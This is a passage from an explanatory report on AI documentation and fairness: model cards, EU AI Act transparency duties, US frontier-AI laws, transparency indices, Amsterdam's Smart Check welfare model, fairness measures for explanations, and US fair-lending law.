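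The results by group matter most to an applicant. Suppose the provider tests its model on 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 of them employees and 1,000 self-employed. The model is wrong about 900 of the employees (10%) and 280 of the self-employed (28%). That is 1,180 errors in total, so a card with a single figure would report 88.2% accuracy. A self-employed applicant would not learn from it that the model is almost three times as likely to misjudge people like her.

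She would also want to know which way the model erred. If 240 of the 280 were good borrowers whom the model would have refused, it is much too harsh on self-employed people. The errors would hurt the bank more if most were defaulters whom the model would have accepted. The test can't show this completely because its data, like the training data, leaves out people whom lenders refused.

Breaking results down by combinations of groups can reveal more, but the number of people in each combination soon becomes small. If the test includes 50 self-employed women under 30 and the model is wrong about 20 of them, the error rate is 40%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. A good card therefore gives the number of people behind each figure. Mitchell and her colleagues showed the value of such breakdowns with a model that detects smiles in photographs. It wrongly labelled older men as smiling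 much more often than it did people in other groups.

### How developers fill in model cards

Most evidence about model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a card. The median card contained about 238 words, which is too short for careful answers in nine sections. Lengths ranged from 11 characters to the equivalent of about 2.8 million words.

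Developers tend to leave out information that would help someone decide whether to use a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the site and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. A sample of 100 gives only a rough picture of a site with well over a million models, but the gap between technical and safety information is large.

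*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components and properties. Software had generated these lists from Hugging Face pages. They averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness overall but only 19.5% for model-card documentation, the lowest of five categories.

Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere, for instance in a research paper. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people checked 500 cards by hand against a template of 39 elements, and they marked an element as only partly available if they had to look for it in a linked paper. The results of such studies therefore depend on how far the researchers expect a reader to search. Information in the appendix of a paper is practically unavailable to a bank employee comparing ten models.

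These figures also give every model equal weight, although many models on the site are experiments that hardly anyone uses. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards and found that models with cards accounted for most downloads. But developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation less often than the section on training.

### One credit model under the AI Act

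The AI Act requires a company that sells a credit-scoring model to a bank in the EU to produce a technical file for the authorities and instructions for use for the bank. Article 86 requires the bank to give the applicant an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues describe these as three layers of explanation duties. For credit models, the duties to produce the technical file and the instructions begin in December 2027.

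The technical file is the fullest record. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to describe the system's general logic, what the provider designed it to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. The file must also contain test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must give the system's accuracy for specific groups, cover possible discriminatory effects and explain why the chosen performance measures are appropriate.

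This file would satisfy much of what engineers, researchers and campaign groups ask for, but none of them has a right to see it. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider writes it for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations accredited to assess products). Smaller companies can use a simplified form, and the July 2026 amendment extended this option to companies somewhat above the usual size limit.

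Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that a provider either certifies its own system or has a notified body assess it, depending on the type of system. Credit scoring falls under self-assessment, so the provider checks its own file before the sale, and an authority sees the file only if it asks.

The bank receives the instructions for use instead. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to be clear and complete enough for the bank to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Much of the information in the file does not have to reach the bank, and even less has to reach the applicant:

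| Information | Technical file | Instructions for the bank | What the applicant can obtain under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose and what the system optimises | Intended purpose | No separate statement |
| Design choices | Reasons, assumptions and trade-offs | Not required | Nothing |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Relevant information, "when appropriate" | Nothing |
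| Accuracy | Measures, test logs and signed reports | Expected accuracy and what may affect it | Nothing |
| Results by group | Accuracy for specific groups and possible discriminatory effects | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Nothing |
| Individual outputs | Measures that help deployers interpret them | Information for interpreting them, "where applicable" | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

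The 28% error rate for self-employed borrowers shows how information can be lost between documents. It belongs in the technical file, and the provider should also put it in the instructions. But the provider might argue that including it there was not "appropriate", for example because the system was not meant specifically for business owners. The bank could then write accurately to a self-employed applicant that her irregular income was the main reason for its decision, without knowing that the model often misjudges people with irregular incomes. The error rate would give her a good reason to ask for a human review, but she is unlikely to learn about it.

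Some of this filtering makes sense, because few applicants want hundreds of pages of test logs. But a sentence giving the error rate for people in an applicant's situation would be short and easy to understand. A bank could include one voluntarily if the provider gave it the figure.

The loan officer is also easy to overlook. Hummel and colleagues, discussing a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, point out that the Act mainly regulates providers and deployers as organisations and contains little about the person using the system. The bank must assign oversight to someone competent, but the Act does not specify what a loan officer must see next to each score.

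### Who has to explain and who holds the evidence

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) argues that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs, and that better instructions would not solve this. A bank's decision may depend on a model from one company, software from another, a cloud service, and the bank's own rules and staff. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result.

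For example, a bank refuses an applicant on 30 May, and the provider updates the hosted model on 1 June. When she complains in September, the bank runs her application again and the model accepts her. Without a record of which version was used each time, nobody can tell whether the refusal was a mistake or the new model just produces a different result. Rerunning a model with changed or corrected data is one of the best ways to test a stated reason, but it works only if somebody has kept the old model.

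The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. A bank that uses a hosted model may control very few of these logs. Banks must also keep the logs they have as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

A bank that builds its own model avoids this gap because it is both provider and deployer. A bank that substantially changes a model it has bought also legally becomes the provider, but it lacks the original developer's knowledge of the model. The original provider has to give it the necessary information, though the Act's text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, includes a clause protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

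The remedy is mostly contractual. Before buying a model, a bank can require the provider to label each version, give notice of updates and keep old versions available for as long as customers can complain. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider. A bank can also store the applicant's data, the score, the cut-off and the version number with every decision, which takes little work compared with trying to reconstruct a refusal afterwards.

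### Explanation Cards

A bank that receives a feature attribution or counterfactual from its supplier's software also needs to know how far to trust it. Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, which document an explanation much as a model card documents a model. Each card accompanies one explanation, and the provider has to state which conclusions the recipient can and can't draw from that explanation.

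The loan applicant's card described earlier gives the advice and its limits, and describes similar applicants who would get the same decision and advice. To find out where the advice holds, the provider tests the model on many cases around the applicant and around the suggested change. If the advice holds only within a tiny range, the card shows this. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that is unstable around both the applicant and the suggested change gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

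Their second example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and SHAP gives his age a value of −0.22, meaning it lowers the prediction. Software can plot the SHAP values for age of many patients against their ages. Even if the points rise from left to right, the model would not necessarily predict a higher risk if this patient were older, though a doctor will probably conclude that it would. Changing his age may also change the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the total can fall even though the value for age rises.

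The card tests this conclusion by varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients, keeping everything else fixed, and recording how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but shouldn't if they are far apart.

The obvious reading is safe when the model is additive, like the models with one curve per feature described earlier. Günther and colleagues show how close a model comes to this among similar patients:

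$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the model, *g* is an additive approximation, *d* is the number of features, and *ε* limits how much a feature's SHAP values vary, on average, among patients with the same value for that feature. If *ε* is 0.0001 and there are 10 features, the mean squared error is at most 0.01. The typical error is then at most 0.1, or ten percentage points if the model predicts a probability. With 30 features, the limit on the typical error rises to 0.3. The guarantee becomes weak for models with many features, although the actual error may be much smaller.

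Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply these cards with their instructions under Article 13, and that deployers could use them to write explanations under Article 86. This would help a bank that can't analyse the model itself. But someone has to design a separate card for each explanation method and use, and the version for SHAP is quite technical. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

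### General-purpose models and the Model Documentation Form

A company that builds a loan assistant on a large language model depends on the model's developer for information about it. The AI Act requires the developer to document the model for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the Act's list of what the AI Office must receive, which applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns the Act's lists into a Model Documentation Form.

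Different readers receive different fields of the form. Companies that build on the model receive the fields on its release date, licence, permitted uses, general architecture, inputs and outputs, and technical requirements, and basic information about the type and origin of the training data. They can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or meet their own duties, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply.

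The AI Office can request the whole form, including the training steps, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, and the computing power and energy used. National authorities can obtain information through the AI Office when they need it to supervise a system built on the model. The public has no right to see any of the form. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it, so the main document the public is sure to get is the separate summary of training content.

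The form has no field for the results of performance tests. The Act entitles companies that build on a model to information that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, but they may have to find out for themselves how the model treats different groups of applicants. Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a separate report on severe risks, such as help with making weapons, but this report would be of little use to a lender.

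Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. Open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they are among the most capable.

### Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits in American states

Three American states require records from the largest AI developers about catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes, meaning events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

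A developer covered by SB 53 must also publish a report when it releases a new model, with some of the contents of a model card, including intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the type of information removed and justify its removal.

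California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state keeps these reports confidential but will publish anonymised annual summaries. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

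The shorter deadline gives officials an earlier warning, but the first report is likely to contain less. A company may know within three days that someone has stolen a model and still not know how. In either state, a credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants would not lead to a critical incident report.

Under both laws, outsiders must rely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its framework. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can see internal records can compare a company's promises with its conduct. How much the audits add will depend on how much access auditors get and whether they have to judge the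 framework itself, since a company could fully follow a weak one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most detailed measurement of what large developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. Companies could respond and disclose more during the process.

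The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects on the economy.

Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish test results but give outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions during training may have memorized the answers, so a high score could be weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

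The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 overstates how much less open companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, none of which reached the top group. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The models covered are now old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among them.

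A company can publish a model without documenting it well. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the models that the index assessed, yet they averaged only 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Chen's roundtable report presents the argument that competition and concern for reputation could produce enough transparency without regulation. The index gives this argument some support for business customers but little for the public, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

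### Whether documentation becomes form-filling

A company can fill in a whole form without learning anything about its system or changing how it works. For example, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that produce an organisation chart when asked to prove that a competent person oversees an AI system. The chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone has ever stopped the system from making a mistake.

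Language models could make this worse, because they can fill a form with plausible text in seconds. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that writes model cards from a developer's files. When the researchers withheld the paper describing a model, the system left considerably more sections empty. This was the right response, since an invented answer would have hidden the gap. Software can copy information between documents for a developer, but it can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran.

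There is evidence in favor of documentation that companies disclose new information when asked persistently. In the 2024 edition of the index, companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. The lower scores a year later suggest that voluntary disclosure can be temporary, which supports legal duties to disclose more than it counts against documentation.

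Another response is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. IAPP suggests that proof of oversight should name the reviewer, state that person's authority, explain what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Annex IV similarly requires signed test reports. The signature identifies someone an inspector can question, though it does not make the test good.

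Providers are most likely to treat documentation as form-filling when nobody checks it, and no outsider checks the file for a self-assessed credit model until an authority asks for it. Authorities could improve the incentives by selecting some files at random and repeating one or two of the tests in each. Providers would not know in advance which results an inspector would check, and authorities would not have to read every file in full.

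## What explanations do and do not do for fairness

Supporters of explainable AI often argue that a system people can understand will also be fairer. This is plausible, because people can challenge an unfair reason more easily once it is stated. But unfairness is usually a difference in results between groups, and the reasons for a decision about one person don't show how the system treated anyone else.

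### An accurate reason within an unfair pattern

Suppose a bank's credit model uses how long an applicant has lived at her current address but not her ethnicity. A thousand people from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, apply, and 800 in each group would repay. People in group B are more likely to rent and move more often, so a recent move is weaker evidence of whether they will repay.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
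|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The bank refuses good borrowers in group B three and a half times as often as those in group A. Yet it could give every good borrower it refuses the same accurate reason, "length of residence". The disparity is visible only when somebody compares the results for the two groups. A real bank could only estimate how many of the people it refused were good borrowers.

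Length of residence is a proxy, a fact that partly stands in for a trait the model doesn't use. Leaving ethnicity out of the model did not prevent the disparity, just as leaving out race did not make the American health-cost algorithm fair. If the bank also kept no record of ethnicity, it would have trouble even measuring the disparity.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the standard measures of fairness between groups. Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the bank approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 that she would repay, and *A* her group. Each measure requires one probability to be the same for both groups:

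- Statistical parity compares approval rates, *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*). Here they are 76% and 56%.
- Equal opportunity compares approval rates among good borrowers, *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A*), which are 90% and 65%. Equalised odds also requires equal rates among defaulters.
- Predictive parity compares how many approved applicants repay, *P*(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A*). The figures are 95% and 93%.

The model looks almost fair by predictive parity, which matters most for the bank's profits, and very unfair by equal opportunity, which matters most to a borrower who would repay the loan. An explanation method can't determine which measure the bank should use.

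An explanation comes closer to addressing individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. Two applicants with nearly identical files could compare the letters explaining their results, but somebody still has to decide which differences between people are relevant.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a welfare model that was both explainable and fair. From 2019 its welfare department developed Smart Check, which selected applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

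Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents, and they published their findings in 2025. The technical analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the accompanying story from MIT Technology Review, which also worked with the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

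According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque algorithms. This is a type of additive model, so staff could see how each of its 15 inputs affected the score. The inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

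#### The bias in the first model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' decisions. The city then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Staff found this by counting mistakes for each group, and they could not have got those counts from the model's readable form.

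Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

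The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The drawback of this choice is that blameless applicants can face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others. If wrongly flagged applicants made up 15% of each group, the model would flag 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants but 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. A blameless applicant would probably care more about that gap than about the equal shares.

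The measures conflict for a mathematical reason. Let *p* be the share of a group that does need investigating, *t* the share of those people whom the model flags, and *w* the share of its flags that are wrong. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *Npt*. For every correct flag there are *w*/(1 − *w*) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) blameless people gives the risk that a blameless person faces:

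$$r=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot t$$

If *p* differs between groups, a model that makes mistakes can't have the same *w*, *t* and *r* for both. Equalising *w* and *t* with the values of *p* in Amsterdam's data (47% and 60%) would leave blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as blameless Dutch ones. Those values are uncertain, since they come from officials' judgements about who needed investigating. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even though it can't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

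#### The correction and the pilot

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model could learn through its other inputs. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

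In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and in a pilot of this size some of it could be chance. Staff could read the whole corrected model beforehand but didn't foresee either problem.

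Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not checked for this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women.

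#### The clients' objections and the city's decision

The people Smart Check would screen had objected long before the pilot. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate".

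A calculation supports this argument. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging one in ten of the other 970. It flags 121 people, 97 of them honest. Smart Check also looked for innocent mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags would have been wrong. Still, a clear explanation of each score would not have resolved the council's doubt that the city should score applicants at all.

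Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not think this justified the new one.

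The city's openness did more for accountability than the readable model did. European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. A city could run the same tests on a black-box model. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results.

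Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, is less informative. It marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists equal treatment and better selection among its advantages, and it does not report what happened in the pilot. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended.

### What researchers claim explanations do

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), Luca Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 scientific articles and identified seven typical claims about explanations and fairness. Some articles claimed only that explanations help achieve fairness. Others made more specific claims, such as that explanations help people report on fairness, find the causes of bias, reduce it, or judge whether a system is fair.

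Deck and colleagues found that many claims about explanations and fairness were vague, lacked a reason why a given kind of fairness mattered, or did not match what explanation methods can do. They concluded that explanations are one tool among many, and that anyone who claims a benefit should specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to help, and who benefits.

Whether explanations help with fairness depends on the specific claim. Reporting the approval rates of two groups requires only the decisions and people's group membership, not an explanation method. Explanation methods are much more useful for finding out why the rates differ. Explanations may also make people feel that a system is fair, but this is a benefit only if the system is fair. An organisation that controls both a model and its explanations can make an unfair model look fair.

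### When explanations themselves are unequal

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model can pass every standard test of its results and still reason unfairly. In their example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

Unequal reasoning can lead to unequal treatment when applicants' circumstances change, even if both get their loans at first. Suppose the bank approves any total above zero, and the model gives one applicant +50 for income and −20 for debt, and the other +40 and −30. Both are approved. If both applicants' debts double, and the penalties double with them, the totals become +10 and −20, and the bank refuses only the second applicant.

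Popoola and Sheppard propose a general condition for fair explanations:

$$P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

*E* is the explanation and *X*<sub>rel</sub> is the set of facts relevant to the decision. People with the same relevant facts should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whatever their group. The hard part is deciding which facts are relevant. The bank in the first example treats everyone who has just moved alike, so it may pass this test if length of residence is relevant, but it fails otherwise.

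They also argue that equal explanations may not be equally useful. One group may find the explanations harder to understand or act on, and none of the measures in their survey of more than 300 publications captures this. For example, a bank could send two applicants equally accurate refusal letters, but the letters might help only the applicant who reads the bank's language well.

#### Language models and applicants' names

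Language models add another risk, because they write a new explanation for each person. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 80 scenarios about hiring, medical care, credit and criminal justice. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a name or another sign of the person's group. The prompt stated the decision, and the model had to justify it.

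Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight of his measures, such as length, tone and reading difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he tested whether the size of the difference within each pair, ignoring its direction, was typically above zero. Almost any two texts differ in length, and he did not compare pairs of names from the same group to see how much the wording changes when the group stays the same.

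Results that include the direction say more about discrimination. Only 4 of 25 such comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one:

- Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men on average, and gave more separate reasons.
- Explanations for Muslims gave fewer separate reasons than those for Christians and used slightly harder language. This rests on only 40 pairs.

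None of the comparisons by race or age was statistically significant. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that changing a name can change an explanation, but it offers little support for the claim that any group consistently gets worse explanations.

The choice of model mattered more. Paired explanations differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 32B and 13 with Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. A limit on output length may have cut some explanations short, if Qwen3 used most of it on preliminary reasoning that Veldanda removed before scoring. He told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

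A bank that uses a language model to write refusal letters could run a better version of this test on its own system. It would generate letters for the same file under many names and check whether the letters differ more between groups than within them.

### American credit law keeps the reasons and drops the effects test

In 2026 the United States separated the duty to give reasons from the duty to avoid unequal effects. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice that disadvantaged a protected group could be unlawful even if nobody intended the disadvantage, unless the lender had a legitimate need that it could not meet in a less discriminatory way.

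The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. As Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains, the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the duty to send adverse action notices, which Congress wrote into the Act.

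The bank in the first example could therefore meet its duty to give reasons by citing "length of residence" to all 280 good borrowers it refused in group B. Under the revised regulation, the disparity alone would not make its model unlawful. To win a claim, those borrowers would need evidence that the bank chose the criterion to disadvantage them, and their notices would not contain that evidence.

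The Bureau argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits refers to intention. It also says an effects test may push lenders to balance results by race, which could be unconstitutional. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted an effects test, and that in 1995 and 1997 Congress did not pass bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. It warns that automated models can "bake in" earlier discrimination. Two of the plaintiffs, consultancies that test lending models for bias, say they have already lost work because of the rule. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but if they are right, lenders are doing less of the testing that would reveal a disparity.

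The Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. The rule remains in force while the cases continue.

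Lenders can't ignore unequal effects altogether. Greenberg Traurig notes that New York and Illinois have their own laws allowing disparate-impact claims, and that borrowers can still ask a federal court to read the Act differently from the Bureau. New Jersey has also adopted a disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). But federal enforcement weakened further in August, when the Federal Trade Commission also stopped pursuing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

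### Where explanations help

Explanations are most useful for fairness when somebody combines them with results for groups. If a bank finds that group B scores lower on average, an additive model lets it divide the gap exactly between the inputs:

$$\bar s_A-\bar s_B=\sum_i\left(\bar f_{i,A}-\bar f_{i,B}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Each term on the right is the difference between the groups' average contributions from one input. Suppose the gap is 0.80, of which length of residence accounts for 0.60, income for 0.15 and missed payments for 0.05. The bank can then train a model without length of residence and compare the two models' errors. It needs to compare errors because the formula divides up the gap in scores, not the gap in wrongful refusals, and because another input might take over as a proxy.

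Explanations can also expose a factor that has no place in a decision. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in a 2024 experiment in which people judged someone's occupation from a short biography, helped by an AI recommendation and an explanation that highlighted words in the text. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, people overrode more of the recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of the AI's stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. People seem able to recognise an obviously irrelevant factor, but a proxy that looks reasonable, such as length of residence, may reassure them.

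An explanation can give an affected person the start of a legal claim. One letter from a bank that cites length of residence as a reason for refusal proves little. If a campaign group collected several hundred such letters and found that most had gone to people in one ethnic group, it would know which criterion to challenge and which records to request, though it would still have to rule out that people in that ethnic group simply applied more often. European Union law on ethnic discrimination covers neutral criteria that put a group at a particular disadvantage, so evidence of that disadvantage could oblige the bank to justify using length of residence.

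## Robustness and safety when explanation is made the goal

Robustness is how steadily a system performs when its inputs shift, either because circumstances have changed since training or because someone has tampered with the inputs. Safety means avoiding harm when people use the system. An organisation can explain a system very well even if the system is neither robust nor safe.

Suppose a lender uses a points table that anyone can read, and the table gives 30 points for five years with the same employer. Then several large local employers close, and long service no longer predicts repayment. Every applicant still gets an accurate explanation of her points, but the lender now approves many loans that people can't repay. The pneumonia model described earlier was also readable, but it was unsafe to use without changes.

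Tampering can also defeat a readable model. Some image systems misclassify an object after someone adds noise too faint for people to see, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out. They are discussing complex models, but a simple one can have the same weakness. Suppose a linear model recognises stop signs by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone changes each pixel by just 0.02 in the unhelpful direction, the total falls by

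$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.02=2$$

If a model's weighted sum is the log-odds that the picture shows a stop sign, a fall from 1 to −1 cuts the probability from 73% to 27%. An engineer could examine every weight and miss the problem, because no single weight is large.

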